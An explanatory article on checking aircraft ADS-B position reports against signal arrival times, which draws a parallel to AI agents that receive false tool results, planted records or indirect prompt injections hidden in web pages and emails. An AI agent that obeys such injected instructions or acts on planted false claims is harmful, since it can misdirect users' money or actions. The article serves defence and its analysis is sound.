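# Checking aircraft positions against independent measurements, and whether the same check protects AI agents from false observations

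## Aircraft that report their own position, and AI agents that rely on reports

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) is a radio system that aircraft use to broadcast their identity, position and speed to anyone with a receiver. *Ins and Outs*, an explainer from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says that "automatic" means the pilot doesn't have to do anything, and "dependent" means the position comes from navigation equipment on board, normally a receiver for GPS or another global navigation satellite system (GNSS). The aircraft sends a report once a second, while a radar sweep takes 5 to 12 seconds. US rules require the transmitter in most controlled airspace.

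Primary radar, the older method, sends out a signal and detects its echo off the aircraft, so the aircraft doesn't have to report anything. Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic (2013), in *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol*, call this independent surveillance, and they describe ADS-B as a move to surveillance that depends on the aircraft's own data. Cost was a large part of the reason. They cite International Civil Aviation Organization figures of $10–14 million to monitor en-route airspace 200 nautical miles in radius with primary radar, and $380,000 with ADS-B. ADS-B also gives controllers more accurate positions. But where it is the only means of surveillance, as it already was by 2013 in thinly populated parts of Australia, controllers have no independent measurement to check those positions against.

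A receiver cannot tell from an ADS-B message who sent it or whether its contents are true. The message ends with a parity field, a set of check digits calculated from the rest, and Strohmeier and colleagues explain that receivers can use it to repair up to five damaged bits. This protects against noise, but a false message can also have valid parity. Aircraft also broadcast ratings of how reliable their own position is, but these do not always drop when something goes wrong. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026), which looks for interference with satellite navigation in reported positions, describes cases in which the position jumped abruptly off the aircraft's track while the ratings stayed high.

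Engineers have proposed adding authentication, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) still treats it as a matter for research. One current proposal, *ADS-B Authentication* by Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), is a working draft. In their scheme, the aircraft uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each message and sends the tag with the message. Receivers store the tags and check them when the aircraft releases the key a little later. By then, it is too late for anyone else to forge a message with that key. A digital certificate ties the series of keys to a particular aircraft.

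Moskowitz and colleagues write that this "effectively prevents spoofing attacks", which seems right for forged messages. But it doesn't help when an aircraft's GPS receiver has locked on to a false signal, because the aircraft would then send the wrong position with a valid authentication tag.

*Aviation Cybersecurity*, a September 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had no defined way of detecting every kind of threat to radio signals in real time and had not finished assessing the risks. The weak authentication described in the report's highlights is in the applications that carry text between pilots and the ground. GAO's November summary, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, adds that the FAA can investigate incidents only after someone reports them, and it describes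 the threats in terms of GPS. Neither the highlights nor the summary singles out ADS-B. They are good evidence that attackers interfere with satellite navigation and that the US regulator may learn of it late, but the evidence that ADS-B itself is weak comes from the protocol's design and the research on it.

### Three routes for a false position

GAO's earlier *Aviation Cybersecurity* report (July 2026) states that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronics that control and monitor an aircraft. Yet Baege, Schaller and colleagues, in *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories*, date the first public confirmation of GNSS spoofing against commercial aircraft to 2023. Both statements can be true if an attack on avionics means breaking into the equipment, because a GPS receiver that picks up a false signal may be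 working as designed.

The threat model of Baege and colleagues includes three ways a false position can enter the system, and deceiving an aircraft like this is one of them. They built their detector for the OpenSky Network, which collects ADS-B messages from receivers that its users register. When an attacker deceives the aircraft, the aircraft and its transmitter are real, and only the position is wrong.

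Someone can fake a broadcast without deceiving any aircraft, by transmitting a message that describes an aircraft that does not exist or gives a false position for one that does. The message is still a real radio signal, but it does not come from the position it reports.

An attacker can plant false records without transmitting a radio signal, by registering a receiver with the network or taking over someone else's and sending the records straight to the server. Baege and colleagues conclude that they can never fully trust any single receiver, since an attacker might send accurate reports from it for a while to build up trust.

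An attacker who broadcasts a false position can put any coordinates in the message, but the time the signal reaches each receiver still depends on where the transmitter is. A defender can measure those arrival times and compare them with the reported position. This check doesn't work against a planted record, because the attacker also chooses the arrival time written in it.

Faulty equipment can produce the same symptoms without an attacker. In eight months of real OpenSky data, Baege and colleagues found many defects but no clear evidence of widespread malicious spoofing. One aircraft, for example, broadcast mostly inaccurate positions over long periods and wide areas.

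### The same routes into an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, taking actions and reading the results. These results, called observations, may be a sensor reading, a page of search results or the output of a program. An agent often has no other information about what it is working on, like an air traffic controller without radar. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that the usual tests of tool use assume that the tools return correct information. These tests measure whether an agent picks the right tool and calls it properly, but rarely what it does with a wrong answer.

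A tool can work correctly and still give an AI agent false information, just as the deceived aircraft reports a false position. For example, a search tool may accurately report the contents of a web page that is wrong. Yang and colleagues note that the agent receives such errors as plausible results, with nothing to mark them as errors.

When a tool result is invented, the agent receives something other than what the tool found or calculated. Yang and colleagues deliberately create such results by changing only the part of a genuine result that bears on the answer. For example, a search for the German chancellor may return Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) similarly replaces the verdicts of tools that classify network traffic, without changing the traffic itself.

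Planted data sits in a store that the agent reads, such as a document collection or a customer database. Anyone who retrieves the false entry gets exactly what the store contains.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect. A false web page is both a bad input to a search tool and an item planted where an agent will read it, so these two routes overlap for agents. The cases can also differ in whether any independent evidence survives. GPS spoofing changes the position an aircraft broadcasts but not where the broadcast comes from. Similarly, *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* assumes an attacker who controls what the tools report but cannot alter the raw record of the traffic, so that record remains available as a check. The paper excludes attackers who alter the traffic itself, because that would change the raw record too. For an agent, then, knowing that a tool accurately reports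 a false input is not enough to tell whether a check can work. One also has to know whether the check relies on the same input.

### False data and injected instructions

Much of the security research on agents concerns a different problem, prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines the indirect form as an attack that gets a language model to follow instructions hidden in outside content. The paper attributes the weakness to applications that combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in a single stream of text, with no reliable way to keep the two apart. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists web pages, documents, emails, retrieved records and tool responses as carriers of these hidden instructions, and the same sources can also contain false data.

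Injected instructions and false data differ in content. "Forward this invoice to the following address" tells an agent what to do, while "The supplier's bank details changed in March" only makes a claim. If that claim is false, an agent that believes it could send money to the wrong account while doing just what its user asked. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a study of attacks on tool-using agents, lists misinformation separately from its several types of injection. It notes that false claims can still change which tool an agent chooses, put unsafe values into a request or prompt an action in the outside world.

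A filter that looks for commands will find none in the sentence about the bank details. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates injection detectors, partly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and reports that every injection in AgentDojo is meant to make the agent take an action. A high score there shows that a detector can spot text of this kind, but it is very little evidence about whether the detector would notice a false flight time.

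Aviation also has both problems. GAO gives the example of a fraudulent message cancelling a flight's clearance, which is an order from someone with no authority to give it. Proof of the sender's identity would mostly solve that problem. An ADS-B report only supplies data, so the controller needs to know whether it is true, and proof of identity cannot establish that. Cross-checking defends against this kind of false data, but keeping injected instructions out of an agent requires other defences.

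### The parts of a cross-check

Suppose a customer returns a rental car and says she drove to a town 60 km away and back. Her account is the claim. If it is true, the odometer should have gone up by about 120 km. This rule turns the claim into a prediction. The clerk wrote down the odometer reading when she collected the car, and he now reads it again and finds that it has gone up by 410 km. This is an independent measurement because she did not supply it. The residual is the difference between the measured and predicted distances, 290 km.

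He still needs a threshold, because nobody drives exactly 120 km. People miss turnings and circle for parking. If he challenges everyone who is more than 5 km over, he will insult a lot of honest customers, and if he allows 300 km he will wave this one through. In symbols, with *x* for the claim, *h* for the rule, *z* for the measurement and *T* for the threshold:

r = z − h(x), and the check raises an alarm when |r| > T.

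*Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) describes a detector with the same parts for small drones, which broadcast their positions through a system called Remote ID. A receiver cannot assume these broadcasts are true, so the detector uses the strength of the received signal as independent evidence of where the transmitter is and compares that with the reported position. It squares the difference, or residual, and scales it by the expected error, so a given difference counts for more when the measurements are precise. For aircraft, the usual measurement is the time at which each of several receivers picks up the message. With enough receivers, the differences in arrival time also give the transmitter's location, a calculation called multilateration.

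Not every consistency check is a cross-check in this sense. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* first compares a suspicious jump in position with neighbouring reports from the same aircraft, then looks for similar problems among other aircraft. This is a sensible way to find interference that makes reported positions jump, but the first comparison uses reports from only one aircraft, so false reports that are consistent with each other would pass it.

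A false report can also pass a real cross-check. An odometer that has gone up by 120 km is consistent with a round trip to any town 60 km away. Baege and colleagues state that a flight track that passes their timing check may still be wrong, especially where few reliable receivers heard it. A large residual doesn't show which source is wrong, since the odometer itself may be broken. In their data, a receiver registered at the wrong location produces a timing pattern very similar to that of an aircraft led off course by false satellite signals.

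Choosing a threshold is harder at scale than at the rental desk. Baege and colleagues analysed more than 1,000 flight tracks an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would have given them over 58,000 false alarms in eight months, a period in which they found no clear evidence of widespread malicious spoofing. They also wanted broad geographical coverage, which meant keeping many imprecise receivers, so they set their thresholds so high that the system could not detect certain attacks.

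Two questions apply to any cross-check, whether it serves air traffic control or an AI agent. Does it catch a single false source when the other evidence is sound? What happens when several sources are false together? A check can catch a single false source but miss several that agree. If the customer has a friend at the rental desk who writes down whatever figure she gives him, the residual will be zero even if the figure is false.

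Baege and colleagues deal with the second question partly by assuming that the attacker has only one transmitter and that, for every flight track, fewer than half of the observations by pairs of receivers involve a malicious receiver. The attacker in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* is less restricted. Several tools may report the same wrong answer, and in one condition they report it with the confidence they normally give to correct answers. Sources can also fail together without coordination if they have a shared dependence, meaning a common input whose errors make them all wrong. For example, two aircraft that both navigate by GPS are separate sources for many purposes, but one false satellite signal can make both report wrong positions.

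## Checking a reported position against signal arrival times

A radio signal travels about 300 m in a microsecond (µs), a millionth of a second. If an aircraft is 3 km closer to one receiver than to another, its message reaches the nearer one about 10 µs earlier. This gap is the time difference of arrival (TDOA). A single arrival time doesn't show how far away the aircraft is, because an ADS-B message doesn't include when it was sent. Both receivers receive the same message, so subtracting one arrival time from the other cancels the unknown sending time and leaves the difference in travel time, which gives the difference in distance.

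A reported position therefore predicts a TDOA for every pair of receivers. With *p* for the reported position, *s₁* and *s₂* for the positions of the receivers and *c* for the speed of light:

predicted TDOA = (distance from *p* to *s₁* − distance from *p* to *s₂*) / *c*

The residual is the measured TDOA minus this prediction.

### A worked example

Suppose three receivers are on a flat map marked in kilometres, A at (0,0), B at (60,0) and C at (0,60). All three receive a message that gives the aircraft's position as (30,40), which is 50 km from A and B and 36.1 km from C. If the report is true, the message reaches A and B at the same moment, 46.5 µs after it reaches C, because it has to travel 13.9 km further. The table compares these time differences with those the receivers would measure if the transmitter were somewhere else.

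| True position of the transmitter | A minus B (µs) | A minus C (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| (30,40), as reported | 0 | 46.5 |
| (10,0) | −133.4 | −169.5 |
| (30,0) | 0 | −123.7 |

Signals from the transmitter at (10,0) miss both predicted arrival-time differences by more than 130 µs. The transmitter at (30,0) is equally far from A and B, so its signals match the A–B prediction exactly even though it is 40 km from the position in its messages. The error is detectable only with C, because the message reaches A 123.7 µs before C instead of 46.5 µs after, a residual of −170.2 µs.

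A transmitter anywhere on the line x = 30 would pass the A–B test. This line is a special case of a hyperbola, the curve formed by points whose distances from two receivers differ by a fixed amount. In three dimensions, these points form a surface called a hyperboloid. Each measured TDOA puts the transmitter somewhere on one of these curves or surfaces. The A–C measurement adds a second curve, and if the TDOAs are 0 for A–B and 46.5 µs for A–C, the two curves cross only at (30,40).

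### Direct and two-step tests

The example used a direct test, which compares the predicted TDOAs with the measured ones. A two-step test instead calculates the transmitter's position from the measured TDOAs (multilateration), then compares it with the reported position. For the transmitter at (10,0), the direct test gives residuals of −133.4 and −216.1 µs. The two-step test gives a distance of 44.7 km, which a controller would find easier to interpret.

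But the two-step test needs more receivers than the direct test. Calculating a position takes at least three on a flat map and normally four in three dimensions, and even then more than one position may fit. The measurements from the transmitter at (10,0) also fit a transmitter at about (−127,−174), because those two hyperbolas cross twice. The direct test avoids this problem because the message already supplies a position to test. Two receivers are enough to show that this position is wrong, but they can't locate the transmitter.

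In May 2022, Naganawa and Miyazaki of Japan's Electronic Navigation Research Institute (ENRI) treated it as an open question which test performs better when both are possible. Their paper, *Theoretical Study on Aircraft Position Verification Methods using Multiple TDOA*, set out to compare the two within one mathematical framework. In *Comparison of ADS-B Verification Methods* (2022), they then reported a difference in performance that depends on the number of receivers. So an air traffic authority that already has a multilateration system needs to know how many of its receivers usually pick up each message before it can choose between the tests.

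Often only a few receivers hear a message. Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic (2016), in *A Localization Approach for Crowdsourced Air Traffic Communication Networks*, counted 63 million messages from aircraft at cruising altitude, collected by eight volunteer-run receivers in Switzerland. At least two receivers heard 41 per cent of the messages, at least three heard 14 per cent, and at least four heard only 4 per cent. A direct test, which needs only two receivers, could therefore use about ten times as many messages as a calculation that needs four.

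The overlap is small partly because of distance and partly because messages are lost. In *Lightweight Location Verification in Air Traffic Surveillance Networks*, Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic found that a receiver misses about 30 per cent of messages even from nearby aircraft, and roughly one percentage point more for every 10 km farther away the aircraft is. If each receiver independently misses half the messages, two receivers will both hear a quarter of them, and four will all hear about 6 per cent. The same paper estimates that a statistical check on timing can cover more than 100 times as much airspace as multilateration.

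A system can also estimate an aircraft's position from two receivers by combining measurements over time. Landzaat, Driessen and Van Hintum (2024), in *TDOA based ADS-B validation using a Particle Filter and Statistical Hypothesis testing*, start with 50,000 guesses at the aircraft's position and velocity, with every position on the hyperboloid that the first measurement allows. With each new message, the program gives more weight to the guesses that fit the measured TDOAs and moves them forward at a nearly constant speed. As the aircraft moves, fewer guesses fit, and those that do cluster around its true position. The program then compares the reported position with this cluster. This test has two steps, but it doesn't need four receivers for every message.

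Starting the guesses on the hyperboloid saves a lot of computing. In Landzaat's earlier master's thesis, *Multilateration based ADS-B validation using a Particle Filter*, a standard filter that scattered its first guesses evenly needed about a million of them to find the aircraft, while the new filter could do it with 1,000.

### Clock error

An error of 100 nanoseconds (ns) in an arrival time is equivalent to about 30 m of distance. *Wide-area Multilateration Airspace Surveillance* (2025) uses 100 ns as a conservative figure for the typical error at one receiver. A TDOA combines the errors of two receivers, so its typical error is √2 times as large, about 141 ns.

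The TDOAs in the example are not independent of each other either, because A's clock affects both. If that clock is 1 µs fast, A–B and A–C are both 1 µs too large, while B–C is unaffected. Two residuals that agree may therefore reflect one bad clock. Baege and colleagues use this pattern to find faults. When only the pairs that include one receiver look wrong, they blame that receiver, and when nearly all pairs look wrong, they blame the aircraft's data.

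Receivers a hundred kilometres apart need a way to keep their clocks synchronised. *Wide-area Multilateration Airspace Surveillance* notes that many commercial systems take their time from GNSS, which leaves them open to jamming and spoofing. The aircraft gets its position from the same satellites, so interference that reaches both the aircraft and the receivers could corrupt both the reported position and the measurement used to check it.

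The cheap receivers in the Swiss study had no built-in synchronisation, so Strohmeier and colleagues corrected their clocks afterwards using the aircraft's own reports. They assumed the reported positions were true, calculated how long each message should have taken to reach each receiver, and treated the remaining differences as clock error. This method is inexpensive and works well when nearly all aircraft report honestly. But the measurement then depends partly on the kind of claim it is supposed to check, so it isn't fully independent.

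Another solution is to calculate the clock errors and aircraft positions together. With five ground stations, one message from one aircraft gives four TDOAs and adds three unknown coordinates, which leaves one spare measurement. Four aircraft therefore leave four spare measurements, just enough to find the four clock offsets relative to the fifth station. Four stations would never be enough at a single moment, because each aircraft would add three measurements and three unknowns. In simulations with stations about 120 km apart, *Wide-area Multilateration Airspace Surveillance* reports typical horizontal errors below 30 m for most of the run. The method still starts from reported positions, but it allows a generous initial clock uncertainty of 2 µs in case some are false.

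A defender can avoid the problem by looking at how the residual changes. A constant clock offset adds the same amount to every residual for a pair of receivers, so it can't make the residual change. Suppose a stationary transmitter at (10,0) broadcasts the positions of an aircraft flying from (30,40) to (40,40). The predicted A–B difference rises from 0 to 39.5 µs, while the measured difference stays the same. The residual therefore shifts by 39.5 µs, whatever the constant clock offset is.

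*Secure Track Verification*, by Schäfer, Lenders and Schmitt, analyses such a check for a single stationary attacker and honest receivers. One receiver provides no security, because the attacker can choose when to transmit each message. With two receivers, the attacker must keep the false track on a single hyperbola, or hyperboloid in three dimensions, where the predicted time difference of arrival (TDOA) is constant. A third receiver in two dimensions, or a fourth in three, leaves at most two possible points, too few for a convincing track. Attackers with several coordinated transmitters are a harder problem. In an air traffic test based on real flight data, the check had a false alarm rate of 1.4 per cent and missed 1.2 per cent of attacks after 25 position reports. Both rates fell to zero for tracks with more than 40 reports.

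This approach assumes that the clocks run at a steady rate. Baege and colleagues call that assumption optimistic, but they found negligible drift over the relevant periods in the fairly precise type of receiver they used. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* warns that clocks in volunteer networks drift at different rates. In these networks, bad timestamps can make an aircraft appear to speed up suddenly even when its broadcast positions follow a smooth track.

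### Receiver geometry and altitude

The TDOA between two receivers cannot exceed the time a signal takes to travel from one to the other. For receivers 500 m apart, that limit is less than 1.7 µs, so timing errors of a few hundred nanoseconds can hide most differences between a true position and a false one. For receivers 150 km apart, the limit is about 500 µs.

ENRI's *Factors Affecting Performance of ADS-B Position Verification by TDOA* (2023) simulated two receivers 500 m to 150 km apart, with timing errors of 30 or 300 ns. Receiver separation and timing error mainly determined how often the two-receiver test caught a false position. The aircraft's altitude, the permitted false-alarm rate and the size of the area in which the attacker might be had relatively little effect. Performance dropped sharply only when the receivers were close together and their timing was poor. However, moving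 the receivers farther apart leaves fewer aircraft within range of both.

The accuracy of the calculated position also depends on where the aircraft is relative to the receivers. The geometric dilution of precision is the factor by which this geometry multiplies measurement errors. Strohmeier and colleagues cite a common rule that values below 6 are good and values above 20 are poor. The average in the data they used to compare methods was 24, which would turn a 10 m error in the measured distances into an error of about 240 m in the calculated position. On that data, ordinary multilateration with five receivers had a median error of 92 m but a mean of 199 m, and 1 per cent of the errors were over 1.3 km.

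Their alternative is to calculate the expected TDOAs in advance for every square of a grid at cruising altitude. When a message arrives, the program finds the five squares whose expected TDOAs best match the measured ones and averages their positions. With squares 150 m wide and five receivers, this reduced the mean error to 122 m. With three receivers the mean was 312 m, and with two it was 27 km. They write that the method does not suffer from dilution of precision. That seems too strong to me as a general claim about timing data, because part of the improvement probably comes from fixing the altitude and excluding positions outside the grid.

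Testing the reported position directly, without the position calculation, has the same problem. Suppose the reported position is (150,200) instead of (30,40), in the same direction from A but 250 km away. Reporting the aircraft 1 km too far out would change the predicted A–B difference by about 80 ns and the A–C difference by about 50 ns, both less than the typical measurement error of 141 ns. At (30,40), the same false report would change them by 2.4 and 3.1 µs, so a direct test would catch it easily, but at 250 km the test would probably miss it.

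Altitude is hard to measure because the receivers are all close to the ground. Raising the aircraft at (30,40) from ground level to 2,500 feet doesn't change the A–B difference and changes the A–C difference by less than 8 ns. Landzaat and colleagues saw the effect with a real helicopter at that height. Their filter estimated its horizontal position and velocity correctly but not its altitude, and two of their three tests rejected 4 to 5 per cent of its genuine messages. When they shifted its reported position to imitate an attack, the tests rejected messages because of the bad altitude estimate, not the shift. Counting those rejections as detections would make the system look better than it is.

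### How large an error the checks detect

ENRI's *Example of ADS-B Position Verification Performance* (2020) describes a test with two receivers, in a scenario that places them 143 km apart. A signal generator supplied messages with false positions spread evenly over a wide area, without broadcasting them. The receivers also picked up messages from real aircraft. The check rejected 99.81 per cent of 626,053 false messages. It also rejected 4.8 per cent of 570,152 messages from real aircraft, close to the 5 per cent the researchers allowed for when they set the threshold at 1,019.4 ns.

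The detection rate is high largely because most of the false positions were far from the transmitter. With receivers 143 km apart, the TDOA can range from −477 to +477 µs, and a false position passes only if its predicted TDOA is within about 1 µs of the measurement. If the predictions were spread evenly over that range, about 1 in 500 would pass by chance, which is close to the share that did. The experiment is good evidence that the check detects aircraft invented at arbitrary places, but it provides little evidence about whether the check detects a report that is wrong by a kilometre.

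A false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent per message would also be a nuisance in a control room, since every aircraft sends messages continually. ENRI's *Research on ADS-B Position Verification* (2022) reports that the check removed some genuine aircraft from the display because they were too low or outside the area where it could measure TDOAs.

Japan nevertheless decided to put the method into service. Japan (2023) told a regional aviation meeting that it was developing a prototype ground station with a timing check and an additional test for sudden jumps in position. The specification requires the system to detect at least 90 per cent of false reports on average, assuming the attacker is equally likely to be anywhere in the coverage area. Some of the planned stations would extend surveillance into areas without radar.

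Waiting for several suspicious messages can reduce false alarms. Strohmeier and colleagues raised an alarm only when the reported position differed from their estimate by an average of more than 500 m over 15 messages, or 750 m over 9. They chose these limits so that none of the 1,341 genuine flights in their data would trigger an alarm, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms to expect from new flights. The rule caught all simulated attackers on the ground within those 9 or 15 messages. An aircraft that gradually departed from its reported track took longer to detect, up to about 40 messages, or 40 seconds if the receivers missed half of them.

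Landzaat and colleagues measured the effect of small errors more directly. They took timing data from the multilateration system that Dutch air traffic control operates over the North Sea and shifted the positions reported by a real airliner. They compared three ways of setting the threshold. The strictest in this trial fixed the chance of a false alarm at one in a million. The table gives the share of false messages that passed this strictest threshold.

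| Size of the shift | Horizontal shift: false messages accepted | Vertical shift: false messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 99.9% | 58.1% |
| 750 m | 98.8% | 30.0% |
| 1,000 m | 87.1% | 17.3% |
| 1,250 m | 33.8% | 10.0% |
| 1,500 m | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| 1,750 m | 0.1% | 2.8% |

According to the paper's summary, the system can tell the real and false aircraft apart at roughly 750 to 1,000 m. For horizontal shifts, detection begins in this range but becomes dependable only at about 1,500 m. The other two thresholds were more lenient, and one still accepted 83 per cent of messages at 1,500 m. These figures are shares of messages, not flights. A flight could raise an alarm even if most of its messages had passed, because the tests tended to accept the first false messages and reject later ones as the position estimate improved.

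The helicopter's altitude problem did not prevent the better results for vertical shifts here, because this airliner was flying at about 30,000 feet, where the filter could estimate altitude well enough. All three tests also accepted every genuine message from the airliner. These results come from a single flight and, according to the paper, depend on the quality of the measurements and on how the operator tunes the system.

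### Timing checks on uncleaned data

Volunteers supply the OpenSky Network's receivers, so the network can't assume that it knows where they are or that their clocks are maintained, as an air navigation authority can with its own. Earlier studies of OpenSky data typically assumed that someone had already removed the bad measurements. Baege and colleagues built their system to work without that assumption and applied it to 83 terabytes of data from central Europe.

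For each flight track and each pair of receivers, the system calculates the residuals and their variance, which measures how widely they spread. A constant clock offset doesn't affect the variance. The system then takes each receiver's median variance across all its flights and pairings, and drops the receiver if that median is too high. Finally, it takes each flight's median variance across the remaining pairs and flags the flight if that median is too high. A median can tolerate a minority of bad values, however extreme, so one faulty receiver can't cause the system to flag a good flight that many other receivers picked up.

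To test the system, they altered the arrival times of 1,964 of the 198,802 flight tracks recorded over nine days to imitate a stationary attacker. The system caught 81.28 per cent of the altered tracks that at least two receivers had picked up, and 97.10 per cent of those with more than 1,000 messages. But 201 altered tracks didn't have two suitable receivers, so the system couldn't check them. Counting these as misses lowers the overall rate to about 73 per cent, which is a fairer measure of how much of the traffic the network protected.

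The system wrongly flagged 154 unaltered flights, or 0.08 per cent, which is fewer than one an hour, though some of these had real defects. It processed an hour of traffic in about five minutes, so a network could run it live.

Some of the faults in the eight months of real data would have been hard to recognise from the reported positions alone. In one case, the reports seemed to describe several aircraft on different tracks, but the arrival times fitted a single track. Two aircraft over central Europe used the same identifier, and Baege and colleagues suspect that the decoding software combined parts of their messages into positions where neither aircraft had been.

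## When the aircraft itself is deceived by false satellite signals

A controller's screen can show a false position even if no one has forged an ADS-B message. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, and Strohmeier, Figuet and Monstein (2025) note that the signals lack authentication, apart from a service recently introduced on Europe's Galileo system. If the aircraft's receiver locks on to counterfeit signals, it calculates a wrong position and the aircraft broadcasts it.

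CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from the association of air traffic control providers, describes civil aircraft as affected but not directly targeted, particularly near conflict zones. PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026), a white paper from an Australian testing laboratory, attributes many of the false signals to military systems designed to disrupt drones and guided weapons. It adds that a receiver can keep producing plausible false positions for hours after the aircraft has left the affected area.

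A 2003 conference held by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, offered no specific defence against spoofing, because the experts thought spoofing was difficult and expected normal procedures to detect it. ICAO's *Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters and Proposal for Discussion* (2026) now lists interference with satellite navigation as a contributor to mid-air collisions, loss of control and flying into terrain.

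### How often it happens

Six European governments reported to ICAO that interference affected 122,600 flights over northern Europe in the first four months of 2025. *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (Volokita, 2025) puts the April share at 27.4 per cent of flights in the region, and more than 42 per cent in some areas. These figures combine spoofing with jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals and usually leaves the aircraft with a poor position or none. An RAF jet carrying the British defence secretary from Estonia in May 2026 lost GPS, according to Air Data News' *RAF jet loses GPS for three hours with UK defense secretary*, but this is not evidence that the aircraft broadcast a false position.

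Figures for spoofing alone are less certain. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* cites an FAA figure of 900 reports a day worldwide in June 2025. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) says the European Union Aviation Safety Agency counted about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to landing. It also quotes a belief that spoofing is 50 times more common than the reports suggest. That would mean 300,000 incidents a year, or about 820 a day, but the factor of 50 is a guess.

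Spoofing incidents have risen 193 per cent since 2023, and jamming incidents 67 per cent, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). Incidents have been poorly reported, so some of the increase could reflect better reporting. In May 2025, ICAO's Asia-Pacific office said it had received no incident reports since the previous year. When it then asked the affected countries for data, India sent so many separate forms that the office had to request a summary.

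### Two flights with false positions

In July 2025, an aircraft flying over Myanmar appeared to be in Australian-controlled airspace over the Indian Ocean, more than 3,000 miles from its true position, for part of a four-minute episode. PNT Labs found no effect on other aircraft there. The aircraft's own data gave some warning. Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite, combines the reliability ratings in each aircraft's messages into a score from 0 to 14. During the episode, this aircraft's score fell from 11 to below 6, and at times to 0.

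*Independent Estimation of Aircraft Positions Using Space-Based ADS-B Data*, by Sirigu, Dolan and Garcia, describes a flight in January 2024 whose ratings fell at first, before it sent messages with no position at all. But during the interference it also broadcast positions in Kazakhstan with high confidence, and controllers there saw a "ghost" aircraft in their airspace. PNT Labs states that the ratings often stay normal during spoofing because the receiver treats the counterfeit signals as genuine, yet in both of the cases it describes from Australian airspace, the ratings fell around the time of the false positions. The January 2024 flight is therefore better evidence that the ratings can't be relied on.

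### What a signature would prove

A digital signature doesn't help here, because the aircraft would sign the wrong position its satellite receiver had calculated. If the aircraft over Myanmar had signed its messages, Australian controllers would have had proof that a real, registered aircraft was reporting a position in their airspace, which might have made the false position more convincing.

Signing the reliability ratings wouldn't solve this either, since they depend on the same receiver. Authenticating the satellite signals, as Galileo does, suits this problem better because it happens before the aircraft calculates its position.

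Arrival times still work as a check, because they depend on where the aircraft's antenna really is. Spoofing can also corrupt the clocks on board, but this doesn't affect the check because it doesn't use the time of sending.

### Aireon's check from orbit

Aireon has ADS-B receivers on the 66 Iridium communications satellites, which orbit about 780 km above the Earth. When several satellites pick up the same message, its system estimates the aircraft's position from the differences in arrival time. It also uses the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by relative motion. The system flags any reported position more than three nautical miles (5.6 km) from the estimated track, as it did for the aircraft over Myanmar.

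Often only two satellites hear a message. According to Sirigu and colleagues, who work for Aireon, at least two satellites always cover an aircraft at latitudes above 43 degrees north or south, while near the equator the chance of overlapping coverage is 80 per cent. Two arrival times give one time difference, which normally narrows the aircraft's position only to a curve at its altitude. A newer prototype called RefTrack also uses the position it has already been tracking as evidence.

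RefTrack uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that alternates between predicting a position and correcting the prediction with a measurement. From the aircraft's last estimated position and velocity, it predicts where the aircraft should be now. It then calculates

z = *c* × (t₂ − t₁) − (r₂ − r₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are the arrival times at the two satellites, and r₁ and r₂ are the distances from the satellites to the predicted position. This is the residual from the timing check, except that it tests the track instead of the aircraft's report.

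Suppose the measured time difference puts the aircraft on a curve that runs north to south, 2 km east of the prediction. The filter moves its estimate east, by an amount that depends on how precise the prediction and the measurement are. The measurement gives no information about any error to the north or south. But the satellites are moving, so later messages produce curves at other angles, which can correct that error.

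When a residual is large, the filter rejects the measurement and keeps its prediction. If very large residuals continue over enough messages, RefTrack treats the aircraft's reported position as unreliable.

PNT Labs describes Aireon's established check as completely independent of the aircraft's satellite receiver. RefTrack is less independent because it normally starts a track from the reported position, and it uses the reported velocity while it trusts the aircraft. If no position is available in the first ten minutes, it starts from the point on the ground beneath one of the satellites in view. That point may be far from the aircraft's true position, and Sirigu and colleagues found that tracks started this way could have very large errors.

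### How accurate the satellite estimate is

Sirigu and colleagues tested RefTrack on an hour of real traffic around Baku in January 2025. Of the 67 flights, 17 showed signs of interference. For the other 50, the researchers treated the reported positions as true and compared RefTrack's estimates with them.

| Share of estimates | Error no greater than |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.967 nautical miles (1.8 km) |
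| 98% | 2.204 nautical miles (4.1 km) |
| 99% | 4.115 nautical miles (7.6 km) |

So more than 1 per cent of the estimates for apparently healthy aircraft were wrong by over three nautical miles, the distance at which Aireon's established check flags an aircraft. The estimates came from RefTrack, a different and newer program, so this figure is not the established check's false-alarm rate. Anyone using RefTrack for the same purpose would need to see several disagreements before raising an alarm, or they would get hundreds of false alarms from an hour of traffic like this.

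The conditions were also favourable, as most of the aircraft were flying straight and their reports were good, which gave RefTrack reliable velocities. It does not have these during spoofing. Sirigu and colleagues write that it performed "generally well" on the flights with interference, though it had trouble keeping a steady track for at least one. They give no error figures for these flights, whose true positions they could not take from the aircraft's reports.

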